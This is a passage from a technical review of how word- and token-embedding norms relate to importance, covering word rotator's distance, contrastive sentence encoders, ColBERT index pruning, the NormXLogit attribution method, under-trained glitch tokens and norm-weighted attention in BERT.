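Suppose we compare *the noodle* with *the pho*, and the norms are 1 for *the*, 3 for *noodle* and 4 for *pho*. The piles are 0.25 and 0.75 for *the noodle*, and 0.2 and 0.8 for *the pho*. Suppose also that the cosine distance is 0.4 between *noodle* and *pho*, and 0.9 between *the* and either of them. The plan with the smallest total distance moves all of *noodle* to *pho* (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30), leaves 0.2 of *the* where it is, and moves the remaining 0.05 of *the* to *pho* (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), for a total of 0.345. With equal piles the total would be 0.20, because the shared word *the* would make up half of each sentence.

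The table gives correlations with human ratings on the STS-B development set for three sets of static vectors.

| Method | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of vectors rescaled to length 1 | 46.3 | 63.2 | 56.3 |
| Average of raw vectors | 54.2 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| Word mover's distance, equal weights | 65.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Word rotator's distance, norms as weights | 67.7 | 70.9 | 69.3 |
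| Word mover's distance, frequency weights | 75.4 | 73.9 | 74.6 |

Using norms as weights beat equal weights for all three sets, although the comparison also changes the transport cost. The last row uses smooth inverse frequency, which gives a word the weight $a/(a+p(w))$, where $p(w)$ is the word's share of all text and $a$ is 0.001. A word that makes up 5 per cent of all text gets a weight of 0.02, and a one-in-a-million word gets 0.999. These weights, which need only word counts, worked better than raw norms even with the worse distance. Raw norms also seem to leave too much weight on words such as *the*, since deleting such words raised the score of word rotator's distance from 69.3 to 75.7 for fastText.

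Yokoi and colleagues got their best results by first removing directions that most words share and multiplying each vector by its frequency weight, which raised the score of word rotator's distance to between 76 and 78. Norms mattered more after this change. With fastText, the average now lost 22 points when vectors were rescaled to length 1, up from 12. Most of that increase came from the frequency weights, which had become part of the norm, so it is weak evidence about the norms that word2vec or fastText learn by themselves.

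Training can also produce such weights without a frequency formula. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* describes word vectors made by averaging a sentence encoder's output for each word over 100 sentences. Further training adjusts these vectors so that, when they are averaged over each sentence, the similarities between sentences match the encoder's scores. The paper reports that this training changes norms much as smooth inverse frequency would, but in a more refined way. On the STS-B test, the 256-dimensional version scored 79.2, against 76.8 for Model2Vec, a similar method that applies smooth inverse frequency explicitly.

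### Contrastive fine-tuning

Modern sentence encoders start from a transformer such as BERT and produce one vector for the whole sentence. Some average the final hidden states of all tokens (mean pooling). Others use only the hidden state of CLS, a special token at the start of the input. Either way, the vectors reflect similarity in meaning poorly until the encoder is trained further, usually by contrastive fine-tuning. This training pulls together the vectors of sentences with similar meanings (positive pairs) and pushes apart those of unrelated sentences (negative pairs). The unsupervised version of SimCSE, a widely used encoder, makes a positive pair by encoding the same sentence twice with dropout, which randomly switches off different parts of the network each time. It makes a negative pair by picking another sentence at random.

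Nothing in this procedure tells the encoder which words to emphasise. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, argue that the training objective itself leads the encoder to favour informative words. Their proof assumes an encoder that averages $n$ word vectors and estimates the probability that two sentences form a positive pair as $\sigma(s \cdot s')$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The dot product of two averages is the average of all the dot products between their words. Because the logarithm of $\sigma$ is a concave function, it follows that

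$$\sigma(s\cdot s') = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{w\in s}\sum_{w'\in s'} w\cdot w'\Big) \;\ge\; \prod_{w\in s}\prod_{w'\in s'} \sigma(w\cdot w')^{1/n^2}$$

The same step works for negative pairs. The product of the right-hand side over all training pairs has the same optimum as skip-gram with negative sampling, if the window is the whole sentence. Words from a positive pair act as real neighbours, and words from a random sentence act as negative samples. Kurita and colleagues can then apply the word2vec result, which gives $\tfrac12\|w\|^2 \approx \mathrm{KL}(w)$.

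The proof applies to an idealised encoder. The relation holds at the optimum of the lower bound, which need not be the optimum of the real objective. It also uses the raw norm, although the word2vec derivation requires centring and whitening. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that many encoders are trained with cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and that the proof doesn't account for how a transformer changes each word's vector according to its context. The proof also assumes mean pooling, but six of the nine encoders they tested use the CLS vector, so their sentence vector isn't an average of word vectors.

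Kurita and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and SHAP, rather than norms, to estimate how much each input word contributes to the sentence vector. For Integrated Gradients, the neutral baseline was a sentence of padding tokens, and a word's score combined the contributions of every entry of its input vector to every entry of the sentence vector. For SHAP, they replaced words with a mask token. They divided each score by the average for its sentence, then fitted a straight line between the scores and each word's information gain. The 3,000 sentences came from STS-B, which also supplied the word statistics.

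The table shows the R² of that line before and after fine-tuning.

| Model (pooling) | Fine-tuned encoder | Integrated Gradients, before → after | SHAP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (CLS) | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.000 → 0.324 | 0.000 → 0.012 |
| | Supervised SimCSE | 0.000 → 0.308 | 0.000 → 0.191 |
| | DiffCSE | 0.000 → 0.316 | 0.000 → 0.007 |
| BERT (mean) | SBERT | 0.244 → 0.229 | 0.005 → 0.107 |
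| RoBERTa (CLS) | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.020 → 0.297 | 0.013 → 0.112 |
| | Supervised SimCSE | 0.020 → 0.291 | 0.013 → 0.145 |
| | DiffCSE | 0.020 → 0.284 | 0.013 → 0.032 |
| RoBERTa (mean) | SRoBERTa | 0.042 → 0.314 | 0.000 → 0.144 |
| MPNet (mean) | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.006 → 0.216 | 0.007 → 0.308 |

With Integrated Gradients, fine-tuning improved the fit for eight of the nine encoders. In the sentence *a man is playing guitar*, for example, it raised the weight of *guitar* and lowered the weight of *is*. The fit for SBERT worsened slightly, but the fitted line became about twice as steep, so informative words gained more weight relative to the others. Kurita and colleagues found much the same pattern with sentences from Wikipedia and two other datasets.

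The results depend heavily on the attribution method. For unsupervised SimCSE built on BERT, information gain accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in the Integrated Gradients scores but 1 per cent in the SHAP scores. Kurita and colleagues put the SHAP results in an appendix because other researchers have called the method unreliable, but Integrated Gradients is itself biased towards long input vectors. Pooling also affects the results. BERT with mean pooling had an R² of 0.244 before any contrastive training, so fine-tuning isn't the only way to get this pattern.

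Word frequency could also explain the result. Kurita and colleagues repeated the analysis with self-information, $-\log P(w)$, which depends only on how often a word occurs. On STS-B, self-information fitted the Integrated Gradients scores of all nine fine-tuned encoders better than information gain did. For unsupervised SimCSE on BERT, for example, its R² was 0.379. Three thousand sentences are also too few to estimate a rare word's contexts well, and the analysis doesn't correct for the resulting error. The experiments support the claim that fine-tuned encoders emphasise rarer words, but they don't show that information gain is the reason or that the encoders store the weights as norms.

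### ColBERT: one vector per token

Search engines can use sentence encoders to compare a query with each document, but squeezing a document into one vector loses detail. ColBERT, a retrieval model from 2020, instead keeps a vector for every token. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the matches:

$$\text{score}(Q, D) = \sum_{q\in Q}\max_{d\in D}\; q\cdot d$$

Researchers call this late interaction because the model encodes the query and the document separately and compares them only at the end. Its disadvantage is that the index takes up a lot of storage. Zong and Piwowarski (2025), in *Towards Lossless Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models*, report that ColBERT's index of MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, takes up 142 GiB, compared with 13 GiB for a model that keeps one vector per passage. Discarding the vectors of unimportant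 tokens would make the index smaller.

ColBERT scales every token vector to length 1, so norms can't show which tokens to discard. Removing the scaling isn't enough to make norms useful. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) tested this on retrieval models that use one vector per text. In E5, trained with dot products and without scaling, relevance depended entirely on vector length, and the directions became almost random. Two other models, Contriever and RetroMAE, learned to use both length and direction.

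Keeping the most informative words instead works poorly. According to figures Zong and Piwowarski collected, keeping the rarest half of each passage's tokens lowers MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 39.7 to 32.6, while keeping the first half lowers it only to 37.7. MRR@10 is 100 times the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, counting 0 if none is in the top ten. In *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured which document tokens supply ColBERT's best matches. Tokens that also appear in the query supplied 69.1 per cent of the total score, and the first tenth of each document supplied 34.3 per cent. Stop words (very common words such as *the* and *of*) still supplied 25.7 per cent.

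### When a vector is safe to drop

Zong and Piwowarski start from the scoring formula, under which removing a document vector is lossless if the score stays the same for every possible query. The vector must therefore never be the only best match. If all vectors have length 1, this is impossible unless another token has an identical vector, because a query equal to the removed vector would score 1 with it and less with any other.

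They therefore changed the model in two ways. They added 32 entries to each token vector, scaled the result to length 1 and then dropped the extra entries, so the final vector has length at most 1. They also counted negative dot products as zero. A vector $d$ is then *dominated*, and safe to remove, if every query either has a dot product of zero or less with $d$ or has a larger dot product with another vector in the document. Their test for this amounts to checking whether $d$ is a sum of the other vectors with non-negative weights that add up to less than 1.

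Suppose a document has four tokens with these vectors:

| Token | Vector | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 |
| B | (0, 0.9) | 0.90 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.57 |
| D | (−0.3, 0) | 0.30 |

C is dominated because it equals 0.44 × A + 0.44 × B, and those weights sum to 0.89, which is less than 1. Even a query pointing along C, (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.57 with C and 0.64 with A or B. D is the shortest vector but is not dominated, because the query (−1, 0) scores 0.3 with D and zero or less with the others. Dropping every vector shorter than 0.5 would remove D, which is needed for that query, and keep C, which could be removed without loss.

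If the document contains only A, B and C, it matters that negative matches count as zero. The query (−0.71, −0.71) scores −0.64 with A and B and −0.57 with C, so without this rule the dominated vector C would have the highest score simply because it is shorter.

The norm does, however, limit how much removing a vector can lower a match score. A query vector in this model has length 1 or less, so removing D can lower its best match by at most 0.3. Removing a single short vector therefore never has a large effect, and removing a long one may also have little effect if it is redundant.

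### Pruning by norm and by dominance

Checking for dominance is slow because most tokens require solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Exact dominance is also rare in real documents because each token's vector usually has some component that the others lack. Zong and Piwowarski therefore reduced the vectors to their main directions before running the test, so the practical method is no longer strictly lossless. They compared this method with dropping every vector whose norm was below 0.5.

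They also fine-tuned the model with penalties that make its vectors easier to prune. The L1 penalty grows with the absolute size of every entry, so it shrinks vectors that do little to improve retrieval. The similarity penalty pushes a document's vectors, especially short ones, to point in similar directions, so that other vectors can replace them. Stronger penalties allow more pruning. In the tests on MS MARCO, another search model chose 100 candidate passages and ColBERT reordered them. Without pruning, this setup has an MRR@10 of 40.0.

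| Penalty (strength) | Pruning by norm: tokens kept | MRR@10 | Pruning by dominance: tokens kept | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (0.1) | 51% | 39.9 | 52% | 39.9 |
| Similarity (0.8) | 33% | 39.7 | 32% | 39.7 |
| Similarity (2) | 25% | 38.7 | 24% | 38.4 |
| L1 (0.01) | 31% | 39.2 | 83% | 39.2 |
| L1 (0.05) | 14% | 37.9 | 46% | 37.9 |
| L1 (0.1) | 9% | 37.5 | 25% | 37.1 |

The two pruning methods performed almost identically with the similarity penalty, but with the L1 penalty, pruning by norm reached the same or higher quality with far fewer tokens. The geometric objection to norms is correct, but it made little difference to the results after suitable training. The success of norms here doesn't carry over to ordinary models, because they became useful only when the training penalised length.

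Retrieval quality fell somewhat more on unfamiliar material. On ten datasets from BEIR, a benchmark covering many subjects, the model with a similarity penalty of 0.8 kept 37 per cent of tokens and scored 45.7, compared with 47.0 without pruning. These scores are nDCG@10, which rewards placing the most relevant documents near the top.

The tokens that survive are mostly the main nouns and verbs. In a passage on the population of New Delhi, pruning by norm and pruning by dominance both kept *New Delhi*, *Census* and *growth*. Pruning by norm also kept a later *Population* and *city*, which pruning by dominance removed as redundant. A norm is computed from a single vector, so it doesn't reflect whether another token already covers the same meaning.

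### Voronoi pruning

Kankanampati, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A Voronoi Cell Formulation for Principled Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models*, replaced the strict lossless test with a measure of how much each removal costs. The Voronoi cell of a document vector is the set of queries for which it is the best match. The error from removing the vector is the average gap between the best and second-best match, counting queries outside the cell as zero:

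$$\text{Error}(d_i) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max\Big(0,\; q\cdot d_i - \max_{j\ne i}\, q\cdot d_j\Big)\Big]$$

The method estimates this with at least 10,000 random query directions. It removes the vector with the smallest error, recalculates the errors of the rest and repeats. It then merges the results across documents, so passages with more redundant tokens lose more of them.

The four-token document shows why the recalculation matters. If queries point in all directions equally often and negative matches keep their negative values, the errors are about 0.16 for A, 0.12 for B, 0 for C and 0.14 for D, so C is removed first. By the original errors, B would be removed next, even though it is three times as long as D. But B's error was low partly because C could replace it. Without C, the errors are 0.24 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.14 for D, so D is removed next. On MS MARCO, skipping the recalculation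 lowered MRR@10 from 38.9 to 33.2 when half the tokens were removed.

The score of 38.9 comes from the standard ColBERTv2 model without retraining, and is 98 per cent of the model's unpruned score. Every vector in that model has length 1, so the method found the less useful half of the tokens using only the vectors' directions. The average score on the BEIR datasets was 45.8 without pruning, 45.6 with 75 per cent of tokens kept, and 44.4 with 50 per cent kept.

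Kankanampati and colleagues also applied Voronoi pruning to vectors trained with the similarity penalty. With 32 per cent of tokens kept, it scored 39.5 on MS MARCO, slightly below the 39.7 for dominance. With only 6 per cent kept, it did better than dominance, with an average nDCG@10 of 0.67 against 0.46 on two smaller sets of MS MARCO queries. Voronoi pruning was also about 120 times faster, though it ran on a graphics processor and the dominance test ran on an ordinary one.

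On the same two query sets, average error predicted retrieval quality with an R² of 0.99 as pruning increased. Kankanampati and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard a token that is essential for a few unusual queries, because such a token's average error is small.

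## BERT, DeBERTa and Llama 2: input-embedding norms as explanations

Pruning a search index requires knowing which tokens matter across many possible queries. Explaining a classifier's decision is a narrower problem because it concerns one label for one text. Abbasi and colleagues designed NormXLogit to produce such explanations with little compute. It multiplies the norm of a token's input embedding, which is the same in every text, by a score that depends on the text and the label.

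### How NormXLogit scores a token

A fine-tuned classifier ends in an output head, a small network that turns one final hidden state into a raw score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. In BERT the head reads only the hidden state of the CLS token, and in Llama 2 it reads only that of the last token. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same head to the final hidden state of every token and take the logit of the label that the model predicted. They call this score LogAt, short for logit attribution:

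$$\text{LogAt}(i) = \text{Head}(h_i)[\hat y], \qquad \text{NormXLogit}(i) = \|x_i\|_2 \times \text{LogAt}(i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the final hidden state of token $i$, $x_i$ its input embedding and $\hat y$ the predicted label.

Suppose a classifier labels *The zither music was not good* as negative. With invented norms and logits, the scores might look like this:

| Token | Norm | LogAt | NormXLogit | NormXLogit, all logits lowered by 1 |
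|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.63 |
| zither | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| music | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| was | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.54 |
| not | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| good | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0.88 |

The norm alone ranks *zither* first and LogAt ranks *not* first. Multiplying them puts *good* ahead of *not*.

The last column shows a weakness of the formula. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering both labels' logits by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. But it changes the NormXLogit ranking, which now puts *not* ahead of *good* and *was* ahead of *music*. When a logit is negative, a longer embedding moves the token down the ranking.

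Abbasi and colleagues justify LogAt by arguing that attention builds the hidden state of CLS from the tokens that matter for the task, so CLS should end up resembling them. However, every token in BERT can take in information from the whole sentence, so *the* might get a high logit because of *not good*, without contributing anything itself. Abbasi and colleagues respond that each token mostly preserves its own identity from layer to layer, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found. Llama 2 has a different limitation. Each hidden state reflects only the text up to that token, so the logit of *not* for the negative label is the same whether the next word is *good* or *terrible*.

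For tasks whose output is a number instead of a label, LogAt is the absolute difference between the head's output for the token and its output for CLS. This fits poorly with the justification, since a token whose output exactly matches the model's prediction scores zero.

### Removing the top-ranked tokens

Abbasi and colleagues tested the scores on BERT, DeBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each fine-tuned for four tasks. SST-2 consists of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. STS-B is the sentence-similarity dataset on which Yokoi and colleagues tested word rotator's distance.

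For the first three tasks, the measure is AOPC, the average fall in the predicted label's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed. In the zither sentence, removing the top third of tokens as ranked by NormXLogit leaves *The zither music was*, and the probability of "negative" might fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Removing the top third by norm leaves *The was not good*, and the probability might fall only to 0.85. Abbasi and colleagues average over removal levels up to 90 per cent. They replace tokens with a mask in BERT and DeBERTa and delete them in Llama 2, which has no mask token. STS-B has no label probability, so they measure how well the model's ratings still correlate with human ones, and a lower correlation is better.

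The gradient column gives the best of three methods: gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, and the norm of the gradient.

| Task | Model | Random | Norm alone | Best gradient method | LogAt | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (higher is better) | Llama 2 | 0.256 | 0.299 | 0.236 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.266 | 0.360 | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| | BERT | 0.245 | 0.311 | 0.367 | 0.364 | 0.423 |
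| MNLI (higher is better) | Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.571 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| | BERT | 0.361 | 0.393 | 0.466 | 0.566 | 0.556 |
| QNLI (higher is better) | Llama 2 | 0.284 | 0.272 | 0.353 | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| | DeBERTa | 0.306 | 0.339 | 0.382 | 0.435 | 0.474 |
| | BERT | 0.273 | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.394 | 0.402 |
| STS-B (lower is better) | Llama 2 | 0.283 | 0.251 | 0.237 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
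| | DeBERTa | 0.430 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.423 | 0.320 |
| | BERT | 0.457 | 0.321 | 0.358 | 0.313 | 0.281 |

Ranking tokens by norm alone beat random ranking in ten of the twelve cases, but in the classification tasks where it did, the margin was only 0.03 to 0.09. On Llama 2, the norm was useful for SST-2 but no better than random for MNLI and QNLI. Measured by accuracy, it did slightly worse than random on those two tasks. Llama 2 got 49.7 per cent of MNLI examples right after losing the tokens with the largest norms, compared with 46.6 per cent after losing random ones.

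Outperforming gradient methods isn't always strong evidence for the norm. On SST-2 with Llama 2, the norm scored higher than all three gradient methods, but so did random ranking. DecompX, a more elaborate method for BERT-style models, is harder to beat. It scored 0.574, 0.585 and 0.460 on BERT's three classification tasks. The norm's improvement over random ranking was 14 to 20 per cent of DecompX's, and NormXLogit's was 54 to 87 per cent.

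The norm's best result is on STS-B with DeBERTa, where it beat every other method. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which many pairs are short sentences that start alike and differ in a rarer word near the end. In a pair such as *A man is playing a guitar* and *A man is playing a flute*, hiding the two instruments makes the sentences identical, so the model can no longer predict how similar the originals were. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that ranking words by rarity or position might work as well, and Abbasi and colleagues did not include either as a baseline.

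### What the norm adds to LogAt

The benefit of using the norm as a multiplier depends on the model. Multiplying by the norm improved DeBERTa's results on all four tasks and BERT's on three, with the largest gain for BERT in classification on SST-2, from 0.364 to 0.423. For Llama 2, it made almost no difference on SST-2 and MNLI and worsened results on QNLI and STS-B. On STS-B with DeBERTa, LogAt was barely better than random, and combining it with the norm was worse than using the norm alone.

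One possible reason for the difference between BERT and Llama 2 is that BERT uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings, while Llama 2 uses separate ones. Lopardo and colleagues found that this choice can strongly affect input norms in OLMo-1B, at least early in training. But BERT and Llama 2 also differ in size, training objective and direction of attention, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

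*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the argument for including the norm, which was that longer embeddings should contribute more when attention mixes tokens. Applying layer normalisation directly to the embeddings makes their norms roughly equal, yet information about token frequency survives. The paper calculated how strongly each attention head favours a token because of the token's own embedding. In one head, this preference had a rank correlation of −0.68 with frequency, so the head favoured rare tokens even after normalisation. In another head, the correlation was only −0.31. The paper suggests that something like information gain may be encoded outside the norm. If so, an embedding's norm could predict importance without causing it.

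The norm at least adds little computation, because it is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary. Most of NormXLogit's computation is a single pass through the model. For a 512-token text in BERT, NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.79 for Integrated Gradients and 2.36 for DecompX.

### Unnatural inputs and the reverse test

Abbasi and colleagues criticise explanation methods that alter the input because they create unnatural text, but their own evaluation has the same problem. Deleting the three tokens with the largest norms from the zither sentence leaves *The was not*, and removing 90 per cent of tokens leaves hardly anything of most sentences. On MNLI, removing tokens at random lowered the predicted probability by 0.36 to 0.45 on average. DeBERTa's score of 0.473 for the norm there therefore mostly reflects the general damage from deleting tokens, with only 0.028 due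 to the ranking.

Subtracting the random baseline doesn't fully solve this. A random selection includes many function words and punctuation marks, while the tokens with the longest embeddings may be mostly nouns and names, and removing those could damage a sentence in a different way. A better control would remove random tokens with the same frequency and part of speech as the tokens with the longest embeddings.

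Abbasi and colleagues also ran the reverse test, called sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens. Keeping the top 30 per cent is the same as removing the bottom 70 per cent, so this test measures how well a score identifies tokens the model doesn't need. The results for Llama 2 are very different from those of the removal test.

| Task | Random | Norm alone | LogAt | NormXLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
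| SST-2 (fall in probability, lower is better) | 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| MNLI (fall in probability, lower is better) | 0.404 | 0.315 | 0.423 | 0.432 |
| QNLI (fall in probability, lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.247 |
| STS-B (correlation, higher is better) | 0.347 | 0.658 | 0.123 | 0.235 |

For Llama 2, the norm beat random ranking on all four tasks and scored higher than any other method on MNLI and STS-B. So on MNLI, the tokens with the largest norms weren't especially necessary, but those with the smallest norms were especially easy to do without. The norm did worse than random for BERT on MNLI and for DeBERTa on QNLI.

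LogAt and NormXLogit did worse than random on MNLI and STS-B. Abbasi and colleagues think this is because the tokens these methods pick out matter through their interaction with the surrounding words, which the test removes. Unnatural input may also favour the norm. The three tokens with the largest norms in the example are *zither music good*, which resembles a headline. The model may process such text better than a random selection of words, even without the *not* that decided the label.

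### A test on grammar

Abbasi and colleagues tested plausibility with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. They used five types of pair, all involving number agreement, and had RoBERTa fill in the word that differs. In *The sister of doctors writes/write*, the decisive word is *sister* because it is the verb's singular subject. A good explanation of RoBERTa's choice should give the decisive word a high score.

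They measured this in two ways. The dot product is the share of the total score that goes to the decisive word or words. Average precision depends only on the ranking and, if there is one decisive word, equals 1 divided by its rank. In their example, *Karla thinks about it*, the decisive word is *Karla*. If the four words score 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the dot product is 0.3, and the average precision is 0.5 because *Karla* ranks second.

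Input-embedding norms scored 0.14 on the dot product and 0.35 on average precision. Abbasi and colleagues call this high alignment and say it confirms that the norms are informative. Their baseline, which gives every token the same score, appears only as a line on a chart, but the five example sentences in their paper allow a rough estimate. Equal scores would give an average dot product of about 0.27 if only words count, or about 0.16 if the full stop and RoBERTa's two special tokens count as well. A random order would give an expected average precision of 0.46 with one decisive token among five, and 0.34 with one among eight. By this estimate, the norms did about as well as chance, or worse.

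This isn't surprising, because agreement depends on syntax. *Sister* and *doctors* are both nouns, and their norms stay the same in *The doctors of the sister write*, where *doctors* determines the verb form. NormXLogit did better, and in nearly every layer its dot product was higher than those of three methods that trace how a model mixes information between tokens. LogAt without the norm gave the best result. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced the logit of the correct word with that of *plural*, the scores in the seventh layer were 0.28 and 0.50.

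### Under-trained tokens

The argument for using norms also requires rare tokens to have long embeddings, but tokens that a model has hardly seen are a counterexample. Developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens in the vocabulary almost never occur in training. The best known is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, originally a Reddit username. Such tokens, often called glitch tokens, can make a model produce nonsense.

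Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain why these tokens can have short embeddings. If a model has separate input and output matrices, the prediction error changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. An embedding that gets no other updates shrinks as

$$\|x^{(t)}\| = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\|x^{(0)}\|$$

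where $t$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, a norm of 1 falls to about 0.05 after 100,000 steps. Without decay, the norm stays at its starting value, which is usually low.

Land and Bartolo used short input embeddings to find suspicious tokens, then checked whether the model could repeat them. Llama 2 7B, the model that Abbasi and colleagues used, failed to repeat 20 of 639 candidates, including *Mediabestanden* (Dutch for "media files"). Twenty tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 are too few to affect the removal tests much. But in OLMo v1.7, another open model, tokens that occurred more often in training generally had longer embeddings, and this correlation was strong across the whole range of frequencies.

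Newer models show a similar pattern. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured input-embedding norms in four open models. They compared these with the norms of untrained embeddings, using spare rows of the embedding matrix, which no text can select, or reserved tokens if a model had no spare rows.

| Model | Norm of unused rows | Median norm of ordinary tokens | Change in norm as tokens become more frequent |
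|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.23 | 0.93 | Rises from 0.78 to 1.11, then falls to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.89 | Rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | Rises to 0.86, then falls |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.02 | 1.60 | Rises from 1.57 to 1.75 |

In Qwen3.8-27B, norms rise with token frequency until a token makes up about one in 5,600 tokens of text, and the rank correlation between norm and frequency is 0.68. Ranking by norm would therefore mostly favour common tokens, the opposite of what NormXLogit needs. Zhang and colleagues estimated the frequencies from public text because the training data is secret. The two Qwen models have the same vocabulary, but their norms peak at different frequencies, so the tokenizer doesn't determine the pattern.

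The pattern can also reverse. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 many of the longest output embeddings belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, so the same should hold for its input embeddings. It is therefore risky to generalize about embedding norms across language models. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), for example, treats it as established that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, citing Oyama and colleagues, whose evidence for word vectors came from word2vec.

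A token with a short embedding can still have a large effect on the output. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *fortawesome*, a glitch token related to an icon library. A model that received it described a game about building forts, but gave the right answer when a space was added to make *fort awesome*. The paper defines glitch tokens broadly, as any that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of. This definition covers 12 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, so many of these tokens may not be under-trained. But if a token that misleads a model as *fortawesome* did has a norm of 0.05, NormXLogit will almost certainly miss it. Even with a logit of 3, it would score 0.15, less than *The* in the zither example.

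## Attention in BERT and translation models: weights multiplied by vector norms

NormXLogit takes its norms from before the first layer, where a token has the same vector in every text. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured vectors inside the attention block, which depend on the sentence. They wanted to correct the common practice of explaining transformers by reading attention weights as importance scores. That practice gives odd results in BERT, because many heads put a large share of their attention on full stops, commas and special tokens.

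### Weight times norm

Multiplying each value vector by the output matrix before adding them up, instead of afterwards, gives the same result. A head's output at position $i$ is therefore

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $b^V$ is a learned constant. Token $j$ supplies the vector $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, and the length of this vector, $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, is its score.

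A separator with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of norm 0.5 scores 0.3, while a noun with a weight of 0.2 and a norm of 4 scores 0.8.

Kobayashi and colleagues score a token across a whole layer by adding up its vectors from all the heads and then measuring the length of the sum. Opposing vectors from different heads therefore cancel, as they do in the model. The score doesn't account for cancellation between vectors from different tokens, which later became the main objection to it.

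### Separators, punctuation and common words in BERT

The first experiments ran BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage was two consecutive paragraphs, and the average length was 122 tokens. BERT's input has a separator token, SEP, after each paragraph.

Norms add information to the attention weights because the transformed vectors in a head differ in length. The standard deviation of their norms was 22 per cent of the mean in an average head, and in the most variable head the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The norms of the hidden states going into the heads varied only about half as much, so most of the variation comes from the transformation $f$.

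Special tokens and punctuation often receive large attention weights, but their vectors are short, so they contribute little once the two are multiplied. The rank correlation between weight and norm was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Earlier researchers had guessed that a head attends to SEP when it has nothing useful to collect, and the short vectors explain how this can have almost no effect. Attention sinks in text generators are a related case.

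Kobayashi and colleagues also compared norms with word frequency, averaging over all 144 heads. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its norm was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. When special tokens, commas and full stops were excluded, the correlations were 0.69 for norms and 0.28 for attention weights.

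These results show that BERT's attention gives common words less influence mainly through the norms of their vectors. They don't show that the norm measures anything beyond frequency, because the experiments included no comparison of equally common words like the one Oyama and colleagues made for word2vec. Also, no tokens were removed to test whether those with high scores mattered to BERT's predictions.

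### Word alignment in a translation model

The results of the second experiment could be checked against an external standard. A translation model processes a sentence with one stack of layers, the encoder, and generates the translation with another, the decoder. Attention from the decoder to the encoder should show which source word each translated word comes from, but earlier studies had found that alignments based on attention weights contained many errors.

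Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer, with six layers in each stack and four heads per layer, on proceedings of the European Parliament. They aligned each English word with the German word that had either the highest attention weight or the highest weighted norm. They then compared the results with reference alignments using the alignment error rate, where 0 is perfect agreement.

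One can align an English word with its German source either when the decoder produces the English word or one step later, when the decoder reads it. Both are possible because, when the decoder has just read *a* and is about to produce *student*, heads in the early layers attend to *ein* (*a*) and heads in later layers attend to *Schüler* (*student*). The table gives averages over five training runs.

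| Alignment read off | Layer | Weights | Weighted norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the decoder produces the word | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| | Best | 47.7 | 41.4 |
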